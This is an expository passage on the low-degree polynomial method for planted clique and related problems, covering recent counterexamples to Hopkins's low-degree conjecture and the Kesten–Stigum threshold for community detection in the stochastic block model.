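Now group the patterns by v. There are at most nᵛ ways to choose the vertices. Let g(v) be the number of patterns with at most D edges that touch every one of v given vertices. Then

Adv(D)² ≤ Σ g(v) × nᵛ × (k/n)^(2v) = Σ g(v) × (k²/n)ᵛ,

where v runs from 2 to 2D. If k = n^(1/2 − ε) for some fixed ε > 0, then k²/n = n^(−2ε), so each additional vertex shrinks the signal by a fixed power of n. The sum can only become large if g(v) grows fast enough to make up for this.

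Two simple bounds on g(v) show that it doesn't. There are at most 2^(v²/2) graphs on v vertices, and at most v^(2D) of them have D edges or fewer. Applying the first bound when v is at most 2√D and the second when v is larger shows that g(v) is at most the v-th power of (2√D)^√D. This base grows more slowly than any fixed positive power of n as long as √D is much smaller than log n/log log n. Each term in the sum is then at most n^(−2ε + o(1)) raised to the power v, so the sum tends to zero.

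Cheng Mao (2025) proves this in *A Tutorial on the Method of Orthogonal Polynomials for Random Graphs* for every degree that is o((log n/log log n)²), meaning that it becomes negligible compared with (log n/log log n)² as n grows. No polynomial of such a degree even weakly separates the models when k = n^(1/2 − ε). If k is much larger than √n, the total number of edges, which is a polynomial of degree 1, is enough to separate them.

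The range of degrees ruled out could not extend much further, because a polynomial of degree of order (log n)² can detect any planted clique with at least 2.1 log₂ n vertices. This polynomial counts the cliques with 2.1 log₂ n vertices, and a random graph without a planted clique almost certainly has none. Its degree is the number of pairs of vertices in such a clique. Evaluating it by exhaustive search takes n^O(log n) steps.

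The same sum also gives the statistical threshold if we remove the limit on the degree. Every function of a graph is a polynomial of high enough degree, so a bound on the full sum rules out every test. A pattern that touches more than k vertices can't fit inside the clique and has mean 0. For the rest, v is at most k, so the number of graphs on v vertices is at most 2^(vk/2), and the sum is at most

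Σ (k² × 2^(k/2) / n)ᵛ.

When k = (2 − ε) log₂ n, the factor 2^(k/2) equals n^(1 − ε/2), and the sum again tends to zero. Below 2 log₂ n, there are too few patterns of any degree. Between 2 log₂ n and n^(1/2 − ε), the patterns that could reveal the clique exist but have high degree.

The calculation is less informative just below √n. If k = √n/log n, each additional vertex weakens the signal by a factor of (log n)², and the growing number of graphs outweighs this loss once v is a few times log₂ log n. Those graphs have on the order of (log log n)² edges, far fewer than log n, so the advantage grows without limit at degrees that theorists regard as low. Yet no known polynomial-time algorithm finds cliques of this size. Trying seed sets takes about n^O(log log n) steps, which is slightly slower than polynomial time. The low-degree method therefore supports a barrier at n^(1/2 − ε) for every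 fixed ε, but it can't confirm one at √n/log n.

### From polynomials to all fast algorithms

These results do not cover algorithms that low-degree polynomials cannot imitate. The main reason to extend the conclusion to them is a record of successful predictions. *Counterexamples to the Low-Degree Conjecture* (Holmgren and Wein, 2020) lists planted clique, community detection, random constraint problems and several problems about finding a weak pattern in a noisy matrix or higher-dimensional array. In all of them, the best known polynomial-time algorithms succeed exactly where some polynomial of degree O(log n) does.

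In his 2018 PhD thesis, Hopkins turned this observation into a precise conjecture. *The Polynomial-Time Low-Degree Conjecture is False* (Songtao Mao, 2026) states the version for graphs and then disproves it. Suppose that the null model is G(n, 1/2), that relabelling the vertices does not change the planted distribution, and that Adv(D) stays bounded for some D of at least (log n)^(1 + c), where c is a positive constant. Each pair of vertices in a planted graph then has its sign replaced, independently and with some fixed probability, by a fresh coin flip. The conjecture was that no polynomial-time test achieves strong detection on the resulting graphs. Hopkins's statement also covers data on triples or larger groups of vertices, entries with other values, and any null model with independent entries.

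The degree has to exceed log n because the polynomials that approximate spectral methods have degree of about log n. Bounded advantage at a constant degree would not rule out those methods.

The conjecture requires noise because noiseless linear equations would be a counterexample. Suppose the data consist of sums modulo 2 of random subsets of n hidden bits. Gaussian elimination, which solves equations by subtracting them from one another, finds the bits quickly. But each term of a low-degree polynomial involves only a few equations, and any few sums look like independent coin flips, so the low-degree method wrongly predicts that the problem is hard. If 1% of the sums are wrong, elimination usually fails. The chance that 1,000 equations are all correct is then about 1 in 23,000, and it falls exponentially as the number of equations grows.

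Strictly speaking, this means the conjecture covers only a noisy version of the planted clique problem, in which a small fraction of the edges inside the clique are missing, and not the standard version, in which none are. A fast test for the noisy version could also be used on the standard one by adding the noise first. But a fast test for the standard version might not work on the noisy one, because it might rely on the clique having no missing edges.

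Hopkins knew of no counterexample without the symmetry condition, but Holmgren and Wein found one based on error-correcting codes. These codes add redundancy to a message so that a receiver can reconstruct it after some symbols have changed. In certain codes, any small set of positions in a random codeword has exactly the same distribution as independent coin flips, so every low-degree polynomial fails to distinguish the codeword from a random string. A decoder can still identify a slightly damaged codeword, because a random string is far from all codewords. Decoding depends on the position of each symbol, and randomly relabelling the vertices of a graph would hide that information.

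The null model has independent entries, which makes the signed products uncorrelated and the formula for the advantage simple. Songtao Mao cites two models with real-valued data and dependent entries in which a polynomial-time test succeeds despite the low-degree prediction that none would. In one of them, computing the largest eigenvalue is enough.

Theorists also use a finer version of the conjecture, in which the failure of degree-D polynomials suggests that any successful algorithm needs time of about n^D, up to logarithmic factors in the exponent. These factors matter for planted clique, where detection becomes possible at a degree of order (log n)², but exhaustive search takes n^O(log n) steps rather than n^((log n)²). The degree of the clique-counting polynomial is the number of edges in the clique, while the search time depends on the number of vertices, which is much smaller.

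### Polynomials that locate the structure

For recovery, the question is how well a polynomial can estimate whether a particular vertex belongs to the planted structure. Let x be 1 if it does and 0 if it doesn't. Someone who ignores the data can guess k/n for every vertex, which gives a mean squared error of (k/n)(1 − k/n). Schramm and Wein asked how much a polynomial f of degree at most D can improve on this. The smallest error it can achieve is

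E₁[x²] − max (E₁[f × x])² / E₁[f²].

All of these averages are over the planted model, where the signed products are correlated, so the maximum no longer reduces to a simple sum of squares. Schramm and Wein bounded it from above by a similar sum that uses a joint cumulant in place of each pattern's mean. The cumulant measures the dependence between the pattern and x that remains after subtracting what the pattern's smaller parts account for. When vertices join the structure independently, a pattern not connected to the vertex in question contributes nothing to the sum, even if it helps with detection.

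Low-degree bounds can show that recovery is hard where detection is easy. Suppose every pair among n = 1,000,000 vertices has a number attached, and the numbers are noise with standard deviation 1, except that pairs within a hidden group of k ≈ 31,600 vertices have a slightly higher mean. If we ignore constants and logarithms, adding up all the numbers detects the group once this increase is around 0.001, but low-degree polynomials need an increase of about √n/k, or roughly 0.03, to recover its members. Between these two values, an observer relying on such methods could know for certain that a group was active and have almost no idea which vertices were in it.

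### Links to other classes of algorithm

Researchers had separately proved limits for several other families of algorithms, and later work tied many of these to low-degree polynomials.

A statistical-query algorithm is designed for problems with many independent samples, but it never sees an individual sample. It can only request the average of some function over the population, and the answer comes with a small error. Many standard methods fit this description, including gradient descent on an average loss. Brennan, Bresler and colleagues (2020), in *Statistical Query Algorithms and Low-Degree Tests Are Almost Equivalent*, proved that these algorithms and low-degree tests have nearly the same power under fairly mild conditions. The observer in the planted clique problem has one graph rather than many samples, so statistical-query results apply to variants of the problem, such as one in which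 each sample lists a single vertex's links to a fixed set of others.

The main result on message passing concerns recovering a hidden vector from a noisy matrix, where each entry is the product of two of the vector's coordinates plus Gaussian noise. Montanari and Wein proved that no constant-degree polynomial estimates the vector more accurately than approximate message passing, a relative of the belief-propagation algorithm for planted clique. The restriction to constant degree matters because spectral methods can need a degree of about log n. Message passing had long been conjectured to be optimal for this problem, and the theorem shows that a much broader class of methods doesn't beat it.

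The connection with physics goes through the overlap between two copies of the hidden structure. Suppose we draw the structure twice, independently, and let X be the number of pairs of vertices that belong to both copies. Let each pair carry a number with standard Gaussian noise, plus μ if the pair is in the structure. As Choi, Patil and Rinaldo (2026) record in *On Statistical-Computational Gaps in Graph Combinatorial Testing Problems*, the advantage without a degree limit then satisfies

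1 + Adv² = E[exp(μ²X)],

and limiting the degree to D replaces the exponential by the terms of its power series up to the D-th power. Two random copies usually share little or nothing. In the full formula, the rare cases in which they nearly coincide can dominate the average, because the exponential is enormous there. The truncated series grows much more slowly, so these cases count for less.

To describe the landscape that a local search has to cross, physicists group candidate solutions by their overlap with the truth and compare the total probability of each group on a logarithmic scale called the free energy. If the solutions with intermediate overlap are together very improbable, a search that changes its candidate a little at a time tends to get stuck before it reaches the truth. Bandeira and colleagues defined a criterion of this kind, named after the physicists Franz and Parisi, and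 linked it to the low-degree advantage. For signals in Gaussian noise, they proved that when low-degree polynomials fail, a class of local random searches fails too.

With these theorems, a single low-degree bound can rule out several families of algorithms. The theorems also help explain why the different frameworks agree so often.

### Many planted cliques

Much recent work applies the method to structures other than a single clique. In October 2026, Choi and colleagues studied a graph with m vertices and γ planted cliques of k vertices each, with no vertex in more than one clique. Each pair of vertices has a number with Gaussian noise of standard deviation 1, and pairs within a clique have mean μ instead of 0. Ignoring logarithms and other slowly growing factors, they found that detection is possible in principle above

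μ = min(m/(γk²), 1/√k),

and that the low-degree method predicts a computational threshold at

μ = min(m/(γk²), 1).

Three simple tests reach these thresholds. Averaging all the numbers works when μ exceeds m/(γk²), because the cliques contain about γk²/2 pairs and the noise in the total is of order m. An exhaustive scan over possible positions lowers the requirement to about 1/√k. Checking only the largest number is fast but needs μ to be of order 1, apart from a logarithmic factor.

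With a million vertices and a single clique of 100, an exhaustive scan could detect a μ of roughly 0.7 with few errors. The test based on the largest number needs a μ of about 4, and averaging needs several hundred. If there are 1,000 such cliques, averaging works at about 0.5, so this fast test is at least as good as scanning for one clique at a time, and the gap disappears. Many small groups acting in the same way can be easy to detect together even if each would be hard to detect alone, although the average still doesn't show who belongs to which group.

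Using the same approach, Choi and colleagues found no gap for stars, paths, simple cycles, spanning trees or perfect matchings (in which every vertex has exactly one partner). They found a gap for thick cycles, in which vertices form a ring and each is linked to roughly Δ neighbours along it. For a thick cycle of ℓ vertices, the statistical threshold is the smaller of m/(ℓΔ) and 1/√Δ, while the predicted computational threshold is the smaller of m/(ℓΔ) and 1. If Δ is constant, these are the same up to a constant factor. Exhaustive search has an advantage only when the structure is locally dense, because a correct guess about its position then captures many weak signals at once.

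Choi and colleagues extend their lower bounds from polynomials to all fast algorithms as a working hypothesis for their own models, and say explicitly that this extension is not valid in general. Neither the lower bounds for polynomials nor the tests depend on the hypothesis. A more practical limitation is that their null model gives every pair the same mean as the pairs outside the cliques. The averaging test relies on this, because it detects 1,000 cliques from a rise of about 5 millionths of a standard deviation in the average over all pairs. An observer who did not know the normal level of activity that precisely could not use the test.

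## Cases where the low-degree prediction fails

Hopkins's low-degree conjecture has three conditions: a null model with independent entries, a planted distribution that stays the same when the vertices are relabelled, and a small fixed rate of noise in the planted data. Until 2026, every polynomial-time test known to beat the prediction on binary data, such as graphs, was for a problem that violated at least one of these conditions. That year, Songtao Mao found such a test for a problem that meets all three.

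### Exact structure inside noisy data

Gaussian elimination is the oldest exception. When each equation gives the sum, modulo 2, of three of n hidden bits, elimination can tell such equations from random ones once there are somewhat more than n of them, while low-degree polynomials need about n^(3/2). For 10,000 bits, elimination needs a little over 10,000 equations and low-degree polynomials need about a million. If a fixed fraction of the equations are wrong, elimination fails, and theorists believe the problem is hard below n^(3/2). Wein argues that this "robust" threshold may be the more meaningful one.

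In 2021, two teams independently found an exception that does not involve equations modulo 2. Zadik, Song and colleagues reported it in *Lattice-Based Methods Surpass Sum-of-Squares in Clustering*, and Diakonikolas and Kane in *Non-Gaussian Component Analysis via Lattice Basis Reduction*. In the simplest version, each sample is a point in d dimensions. Its coordinate along a hidden direction u is exactly +1 or −1, and its coordinates in all other directions are Gaussian noise. Low-degree polynomials need about d² samples to find u. Zadik and colleagues find it in polynomial time with d + 1 samples and prove that no method can reliably find u with d − 1.

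Their algorithm starts from the fact that any d + 1 points z₁, z₂, … in d dimensions satisfy a linear relation

λ₁z₁ + λ₂z₂ + … = 0,

whose multipliers a program can compute. Taking the coordinate along u on both sides gives

λ₁x₁ + λ₂x₂ + … = 0,

where each x is an unknown +1 or −1. The direction u has dropped out, and the remaining task is to find small whole numbers that satisfy one equation with known coefficients. The Lenstra–Lenstra–Lovász (LLL) algorithm does this by looking for a short vector in a lattice, a regular grid of points. With the signs in hand, the program solves ordinary linear equations for u.

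This works only because the values along u are exact. Diakonikolas and Kane's version tolerates only errors that are exponentially small in d. Zadik and colleagues note that with errors that are inverse-polynomial in d, a closely related problem is hard if certain worst-case lattice problems are hard for quantum computers, a standard assumption in cryptography.

Data can therefore contain a lot of noise and still fail Hopkins's noise condition, which requires noise that also blurs the signal. The standard planted clique problem fails it too. Zadik and colleagues have no concrete reason to think that LLL could find cliques, but they think there is somewhat better reason to believe that the version with missing edges is hard.

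### Codes that survive noise

The error-correcting codes of Holmgren and Wein tolerate noise but lack symmetry, because the decoder needs the position of every symbol. In their binary example, with codewords of n bits, the low-degree advantage is zero up to degree about n/30, and the decoder can correct errors in 1/60 of the positions.

Holmgren and Wein also found an example that keeps the symmetry, using real-valued data. Each number encodes a code symbol and its position, so shuffling the numbers loses no information. Hopkins's noise replaced some of the numbers and left the others exactly unchanged, which left enough correct symbols for the decoder to succeed. The example met all of Hopkins's conditions as stated, so it refuted the conjecture for real-valued data. They proposed adding a little Gaussian noise to every number instead, which blocks their example.

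The low-degree prediction can fail even under heavy noise. In *Expanders Meet Reed-Muller*, Błasiok, Lou and colleagues (2026) studied equations modulo 2 in which the observer knows which variables appear in each equation. They chose these variables so that no small set of equations cancels out, which makes low-degree polynomials fail. Yet a decoder that runs in time polynomial in the number of equations can separate the planted equations from random ones when a third of the right-hand sides are wrong. This example also lacks symmetry, because the pattern of variables is specially designed.

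### Hiding a code among relabelled vertices

Buhai, Hsieh and colleagues (2025) combined noise tolerance with full relabelling symmetry in *The Quasi-Polynomial Low-Degree Conjecture is False*. They take a random polynomial p of degree below m over a finite field with about n elements. For each of about n/2 vertices, they pick a random point α and write the pair (α, p(α)) in binary. These bits determine the vertex's edges to a group of about 2 log₂ n special vertices. All other edges are set by coin flips, and a random relabelling hides which vertices are special.

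Any m − 1 values of such a polynomial are independent and uniform, just as two points on a parabola give no information about the height of a third. The entries for any m − 1 pairs of vertices are therefore distributed exactly like coin flips, and the low-degree advantage is zero up to degree m − 1. If noise replaces a fraction ε of the entries, m can be as large as n^(1 − 6ε).

The test tries every ordered choice of special vertices, reads off the points, and runs an algorithm that lists every polynomial passing through enough of them. It doesn't need most of the points to be intact, although with a million vertices and 1% noise, about two thirds of them would have all 40 bits unchanged.

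For a degree this high, the finer version of the conjecture predicts a running time exponential in a power of n. The test takes only n^O(log n), which refutes that version. But the test is hardly practical, because there are about 10²⁴⁰ ordered choices of 40 vertices among a million. The result also left open whether a polynomial-time test could beat the prediction for graphs that meet all of Hopkins's conditions. A variant of the construction allows a polynomial-time test, but it uses three-dimensional arrays with two very short sides. These arrays have few orderings to try, but they lack the symmetry that Hopkins required.

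### A graph built from Reed–Muller codes

Songtao Mao's construction removes the search. It gives each vertex a hidden address, a string of m bits, where m is a constant times log₂ n. A Reed–Muller code is the set of all polynomials modulo 2 in these bits with degree at most r, such as x₁x₂x₅ + x₃. Mao takes r to be at least 3 and builds the graph in four steps.

1. Choose K polynomials f₁, …, f_K from the code such that every sum of some of them equals 1 on almost exactly half of all addresses. K is of order (log n)^r.
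2. Choose n addresses and give each vertex the vector v of the K values that the polynomials take at its address. Because the polynomials are so well balanced, the addresses can be chosen so that no small set of vectors adds up to zero modulo 2. "Small" here means up to some L of order (log n)^(r − 1).
3. Fill a symmetric K × K table with coin flips, leaving zeros on the diagonal. For two vertices with vectors v and w, add up the table entries in the rows where v has a 1 and the columns where w has a 1. Draw an edge if the sum is odd.
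4. Relabel the vertices at random.

Small sets of edges look random because any L/2 pairs of vertices involve at most L vectors, none of which is a sum of others. If each vector had a single 1, in a different position from the rest, a different entry of the table would determine each edge, and the edges would be independent coin flips. A change of coordinates turns any independent vectors into this case. The advantage is therefore exactly zero up to a degree of order (log n)^(r − 1), which is higher than the conjecture requires. But the whole graph, apart from its labelling, depends on only about K²/2 coin flips instead of n²/2.

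Without noise, a simple rank test would expose this, because the adjacency matrix has rank at most K modulo 2, whereas a random one has rank close to n. Noise ruins the test because almost every column of such a large matrix contains some replaced entries. Mao's test uses much shorter columns. It picks a constant times log₂ n vertices as anchors, along with √n other vertices, and records the edges between each of these other vertices and the anchors as a column of bits.

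These columns have so few rows that √n of them are linearly dependent in any graph, so the test lengthens them with a monomial lift. Each lifted column has one entry for every set of up to s anchors, which is 1 if the vertex has edges to all of them and 0 otherwise. With three anchors and s = 2, the bits (1, 0, 1) become (1, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0). These entries are a 1 for the empty set, the three original bits, and the three products of two bits. The test then finds the rank of the lifted matrix by Gaussian elimination and reports a planted graph if the columns are dependent.

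In a random graph, the lifted matrix has many more rows than columns, and a theorem about Reed–Muller codes shows that its columns are almost certainly independent. In the planted graph, a polynomial of degree at most r in a vertex's address determines whether the vertex has an edge to a given anchor. Each row of the lifted matrix lists the values of a product of s such polynomials, which has degree at most rs. With a suitable choice of s, the polynomials of degree at most rs form a space of dimension well below √n, so the √n columns can't all be independent.

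The test tolerates noise because the columns are short. If the noise rate is low enough, the probability that noise leaves a column unchanged shrinks only as a small power of n. The number of clean columns then still exceeds the dimension of the space of polynomials, so they are linearly dependent. Adding the damaged columns to the matrix can't make the clean ones independent. The test doesn't require identifying the clean columns, recovering the labelling or knowing the noise rate.

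Building the lifted matrix and finding its rank takes fewer than n² steps, so the total time is O(n²), which is linear in the size of the input. A variant reads only about n^(1/4) log n of the vertex pairs. The noise rate must be below some positive constant, but this still refutes the conjecture, which was that the problem is hard at every fixed positive rate.

Like many in this field, this result concerns very large n. An explicit version of the construction uses addresses of 12 log₂ n bits, or 240 bits for a million vertices. Polynomials of degree 3 in 240 bits form a space of dimension 2.3 million, but the matrix has only 1,000 columns, so the proof gives no guarantee at this size.

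Mao worked on the proof with ChatGPT models. GPT 5.4 had replied that an earlier approach could not combine symmetry with efficient decoding. The final construction and the rank argument came out of several rounds of discussion with GPT 5.6, and GPT 6 helped reduce the running time to O(n²).

### Null models with dependent entries

Researchers often apply the low-degree method to null models whose entries are not independent, although Hopkins's conjecture does not cover such models. The prediction can fail for them even when the problem does not involve an error-correcting code.

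*Low-Degree Method Fails to Predict Robust Subspace Recovery* (Jia and Vijayaraghavan, 2026) gives an especially simple case. Under the null model, each sample is a Gaussian vector in n dimensions multiplied by its own random scale, so the samples' lengths vary widely. Under the planted model, a small fraction of the samples lie exactly at the origin. In one setting with 10,000 dimensions, about nine of about 920 samples are at the origin. A program can tell the two models apart just by looking for zeros, and it still succeeds if each point moves slightly or if fresh samples from the null model replace some of the points. Yet the low-degree advantage stays bounded up to a degree that is a power of n, which would normally suggest that even quasi-polynomial time is not enough.

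Polynomials detect unusually large values well because powers magnify them. But a small cluster of points near zero hardly changes any average of powers, especially when the null model produces vectors of many lengths. Jia and Vijayaraghavan conclude that the low-degree method misses algorithms based on anti-concentration, the property that a distribution puts little probability in any small region.

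Buhai and colleagues found a similar failure involving eigenvalues. In their example, matrices from the null model have no positive eigenvalue, while those from the planted model have one very small positive eigenvalue. Computing the largest eigenvalue distinguishes the two models, even with noise. Taking powers of the matrix imitates this computation only if the largest eigenvalue exceeds the others by a fixed percentage. An eigenvalue 0.1% larger than each of 10,000 others outweighs them combined only when the matrix is raised to a power of more than 9,000, compared with about 40 when it is 25% larger.

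### Where the prediction is a theorem

The prediction is correct under a stronger symmetry condition. In *Rigorous Implications of the Low-Degree Heuristic*, Hsieh, Kane and colleagues consider strings of n bits whose distribution stays the same under every reordering of the positions, so only the number of ones can carry information. They prove that if the low-degree advantage tends to zero at degree C log n for a large enough constant C, the noisy planted string is statistically indistinguishable from coin flips, even by tests with unlimited running time.

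This rules out a gap, but the result doesn't extend to graphs. Relabelling the vertices of a graph reorders the pairs in only a limited number of ways, which means that many properties besides the number of edges can carry information. A planted clique of n^0.4 vertices with a few missing edges has vanishing low-degree advantage, but exhaustive search still detects it.

For matrices with Gaussian entries, Hsieh and colleagues prove the weaker result that no count of a single constant-size pattern can detect the noisy structure if the advantage is small. Ruling out spectral methods in the same way would require extending this result to patterns with about log n vertices.

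### What a low-degree bound is still worth

These examples arguably matter little for the problems people care about. Most of them contain a hidden algebraic rule designed to make the prediction fail. In planted clique and community detection, the chance of an edge depends only on which groups its endpoints belong to, and none of the new tests finds smaller cliques or fainter communities. For problems as well studied as these, Buhai and colleagues regard the decades of failed attempts to find a better algorithm as perhaps the strongest evidence of hardness.

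Some failures involve no hidden algebra, including the examples with a cluster of points at the origin and a small eigenvalue. Wein also describes a problem in which a label passes down a branching tree with occasional errors, and the observer has to guess the label at the root from those at the leaves. Belief propagation is fast and does as well as any method can, but low-degree polynomials fail over part of the range where it succeeds. These cases lie outside Hopkins's conditions, but so do many problems that researchers have applied the low-degree method to.

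A low-degree bound still proves that a large class of algorithms fails, but concluding that all fast algorithms fail now requires a separate argument, even for a problem that satisfies every condition Hopkins listed. Buhai and colleagues advise particular caution with new problems, including those used in cryptographic schemes whose designers cited low-degree bounds as evidence of security.

Researchers still use the low-degree method, often stating its assumption explicitly. In *Strong Refutation of Random Ordering CSPs*, Yu (2026) asks how many random constraints on the ranking of n items a fast algorithm needs to certify that no ranking satisfies many more of them than a random one would. Yu proves that the algorithm works, but the claim that no fast algorithm can succeed with substantially fewer constraints is conditional on the low-degree conjecture. *Algorithmic Contiguity from Low-Degree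 Heuristic II* (2026) also presents its barriers to recovery as conditional evidence.

Theorists now want a condition that excludes the algebraic examples but keeps the natural problems. Mao suggests ruling out algebraic structure that a fast algorithm can still detect after noise is added, but leaves open which natural assumptions would achieve this. This approach risks being circular, because the conjecture is supposed to predict whether a fast algorithm can detect the structure. To be useful, the condition would have to be something researchers can check from the model's definition.

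The prediction could be restricted to planted models that a program can generate quickly from scratch, as it can for planted clique. Mao's sampler relies on a precomputed list of suitable addresses, and it is not known whether a polynomial-time program could do without such help. This restriction would exclude the counterexample for now, but it isn't clear why being easy to generate should make a structure harder to detect. Buhai and colleagues doubt that any single tractable criterion will capture all efficient algorithms, and suggest proving which algorithms a low-degree bound rules out.

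## Community detection: thresholds predicted by physics and then proved

Many networks contain groups whose members link to one another more often than to other vertices. The stochastic block model is the standard random graph model with such groups. It assigns each of n vertices to one of q groups uniformly at random, so the groups have nearly equal sizes. It then connects each pair of vertices with probability a/n if they are in the same group and b/n otherwise. The task is to find the groups from the edges, given q, a and b.

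With a and b fixed, a vertex has on average d = (a + (q − 1)b)/q edges, however large the graph becomes. The groups cannot be recovered completely from such a sparse graph, because a vertex has no edges with probability about e^(−d), and the graph gives no information about which group such a vertex belongs to. When d = 5, this affects about 67 vertices in 10,000. The usual goal is therefore weak recovery, which means labelling a larger share of the vertices correctly than the 1/q achieved by guessing, by a margin that doesn't vanish as n grows. The group names are arbitrary, so accuracy is measured using the matching of names that makes the most labels correct.

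All groups in this model have the same average degree, which makes it a difficult case. If members of one group had more edges than members of another, sorting the vertices by degree would be enough for weak recovery.

### A threshold from belief propagation

The prediction came from Decelle, Krzakala and colleagues (2011), who applied a technique from the physics of disordered magnets to the block model in *Phase transition in the detection of modules in sparse networks* and gave the full analysis in *Asymptotic analysis of the stochastic block model for modular networks* (2011). The algorithmic form of this technique is belief propagation, which Deshpande and Montanari later adapted to planted clique.

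For every edge between i and j, the algorithm stores an estimate ψ(i→j, t) of the probability that i belongs to group t, leaving out any evidence that came from j. In each round it replaces these estimates by

ψ(i→j, t) ∝ e^(−h(t)) × Π [ Σ c(t, s) ψ(k→i, s) ],

where the product runs over all neighbours k of i except j, the sum runs over the groups s, and c(t, s) is a if t = s and b otherwise. The factor e^(−h(t)) accounts for the missing edges by making a group less likely if it already seems too full. A round takes time proportional to n. The formula treats the neighbours of i as independent sources of evidence, which is correct if the graph is a tree. Sparse random graphs do look like trees around almost every vertex, out to a distance of order log n.

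Setting every estimate to 1/q always solves these equations, and this solution carries no information about the groups. Decelle and colleagues asked whether the algorithm stays there when it starts slightly away from it. A small disturbance in one estimate shrinks by a factor of

λ = (a − b) / (a + (q − 1)b)

each time it passes along an edge. But about d^ℓ vertices lie ℓ steps from any given vertex, and the sum of that many independent disturbances grows like the square root of their number. Over ℓ steps the combined disturbance therefore changes by a factor of (dλ²)^(ℓ/2). If dλ² is below 1 it dies out, and if dλ² is above 1 it grows until the algorithm settles on an informative solution. Written in terms of a and b, the condition for growth is

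(a − b)² > q(a + (q − 1)b).

This is the Kesten–Stigum threshold, named after two probabilists who found the same condition in 1966 while studying branching processes.

With two groups and an average degree of 5, the condition fails for a = 7 and b = 3, because the left side is 16 and the right side is 20. It holds for a = 8 and b = 2, which raises the left side to 36. About 9.8 million vertices lie ten steps away from a given vertex. In the weaker case, a disturbance at each of them shrinks by a factor of 0.4¹⁰, or about 0.0001, before reaching that vertex, and their combined effect there is about a third the size of a single original disturbance. In the stronger case, the combined effect is about 19 times the size of a single disturbance.

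A network whose vertices average 3.5 neighbours in their own group and 1.5 in the other is below the threshold, while one with averages of 4 and 1 is above it. A preference of 3.5 to 1.5 can leave no usable trace because purely random graphs also have splits that look meaningful. Decelle and colleagues give the example of a random graph in which every vertex has three edges, which can be cut into equal halves with only about 11% of the edges running between them. Most community detection programs report such halves as communities.

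The prediction also corrected an assumption about a common benchmark, a graph of 128 vertices in four groups with an average of 16 edges per vertex. On large graphs with four groups and the same average, a good algorithm needs more than 7 of each vertex's 16 edges, on average, to stay inside its group. Researchers had assumed that anything above 4, the number expected by chance, would be enough.

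### Two equal groups have no gap

Mathematicians proved the whole prediction for networks with two groups within a few years. Mossel, Neeman and Sly proved that weak recovery is impossible at or below the threshold, whatever the running time. Massoulié, and separately Mossel, Neeman and Sly, found polynomial-time algorithms that achieve weak recovery everywhere above it.

The impossibility proof uses the tree around a starting vertex. Moving outward along the edges, each vertex copies the group of the one before it with probability λ and otherwise gets one at random. Suppose an observer learns the true group of every vertex exactly ℓ steps away. For two groups with dλ² ≤ 1, the information this gives about the starting vertex's group tends to zero as ℓ grows. The rest of the graph can add evidence only through those distant vertices, so it doesn't help either. Mossel, Sly and Sohn (2022)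 explain in *Exact Phase Transitions for Stochastic Block Models and Reconstruction on Trees* that the delicate step is showing that the absence of edges to the rest of the graph reveals nothing.

The statistical and computational thresholds therefore coincide for two equal groups. No method does better than chance when a = 7 and b = 3, however much computation it uses, but known fast methods do when a = 8 and b = 2.

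### Walks that never turn back

Finding an algorithm that works all the way down to the threshold was difficult. The first spectral algorithm for planted clique used the second eigenvector of the adjacency matrix. Looking for the groups in that eigenvector works well in dense graphs, but it fails in sparse ones because a few vertices have far more edges than average.

A vertex with Δ neighbours gives the adjacency matrix an eigenvalue of at least √Δ, because many walks go back and forth between that vertex and its neighbours. The highest degree in the graph grows slowly but without limit, like log n/log log n, while the eigenvalue that the groups produce stays fixed. In a large enough graph, the leading eigenvectors therefore concentrate on the highest-degree vertices and those around them. Deleting the highest-degree vertices removes the unwanted eigenvalues but also discards evidence about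 the groups.

In 2013, Krzakala and colleagues proposed using the non-backtracking matrix instead. It has a row and a column for each direction of each edge. The entry for the steps u→v and v→w is 1 unless w is u, so powers of the matrix count only walks that never immediately reverse a step. These walks can't go back and forth between a high-degree vertex and its neighbors, so high-degree vertices lose their special influence.

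Bordenave, Lelarge and Massoulié later proved where the eigenvalues lie. With two groups, one eigenvalue is close to d. A second, which carries the information about the groups, is close to dλ = (a − b)/2 if dλ > √d, which is the Kesten–Stigum condition again. All the others are at most about √d in size. For a = 8 and b = 2, dλ is 3, which exceeds √d = √5 ≈ 2.24, so the second eigenvalue is separate from the rest. For a = 7 and b = 3, d is the same but dλ is only 2, so the second eigenvalue can't be distinguished from the others.

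This agreement arises because belief propagation also leaves out what came from j when it computes an estimate for j, and its response to small disturbances is λ times the non-backtracking matrix. The disturbance that points towards the true groups therefore grows by a factor of λ × dλ = dλ² per round.

### How a gap opens with more groups

Abbe and Sandon proved that polynomial-time algorithms achieve weak recovery above the Kesten–Stigum threshold for every fixed number of groups. With five or more groups, however, exhaustive search can succeed below it.

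Decelle and colleagues found the hard region by running belief propagation twice, once from random estimates and once from the true groups. Their clearest example has five groups and no edges inside any of them (a = 0). This is a graph colouring problem, since each group can take one colour without any edge joining two vertices of the same colour. As the average degree rises, they found four phases:

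- Below 12.84, both runs end at the uninformative solution.
- Between 12.84 and 13.23, the run from the true groups stays near them. But exponentially many unrelated groupings fit the graph equally well, so nobody could tell which one is right.
- Between 13.23 and 16, exhaustive search would find groups resembling the true ones, but belief propagation from a random start almost always ends at the uninformative solution.
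- Above 16, which is the Kesten–Stigum threshold, both runs find the groups.

In *Slow Beats Fast at the Kesten-Stigum Threshold*, Ghandali (2026) reproduced the hard region for five groups in simulations with up to 300,000 vertices and measured the first boundary to within 1% of its predicted value.

Results about trees help explain why an algorithm that starts with no knowledge of the groups can't use the information in the graph. With five or more groups, and slightly below the threshold, the exact groups of all the distant vertices give some information about the vertex in the middle. This information is entirely in their precise arrangement, so the number of distant vertices in each group reveals none of it, and enough random errors in their labels destroy it. An algorithm that begins with random estimates effectively has labels for the distant vertices that are nearly all noise.

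Banks, Moore, Neeman and Netrapalli proved that recovery is possible below the threshold by analysing a search through all partitions for one with the right numbers of edges inside and between groups. The table summarises when a gap is known to exist. "Assortative" means more edges inside groups than between them (a > b), and "disassortative" means fewer.

| Groups | Type | What is known |
|---|---|---|
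| 2 | Both | No gap |
| 3 | Both | No gap if the average degree is large enough; physicists predict none at any degree |
| 4 | Assortative | No gap if the average degree is large enough; physicists predict none at any degree |
| 4 | Disassortative | Gap at some low degrees, none at high ones; the predicted change is at about 22.3 |
| 5 to 10 | Assortative | Gap for some a and b, though accounts of the proof differ |
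| 5 or more | Disassortative | Gap for some a and b |
| 11 or more | Assortative | Gap for some a and b |

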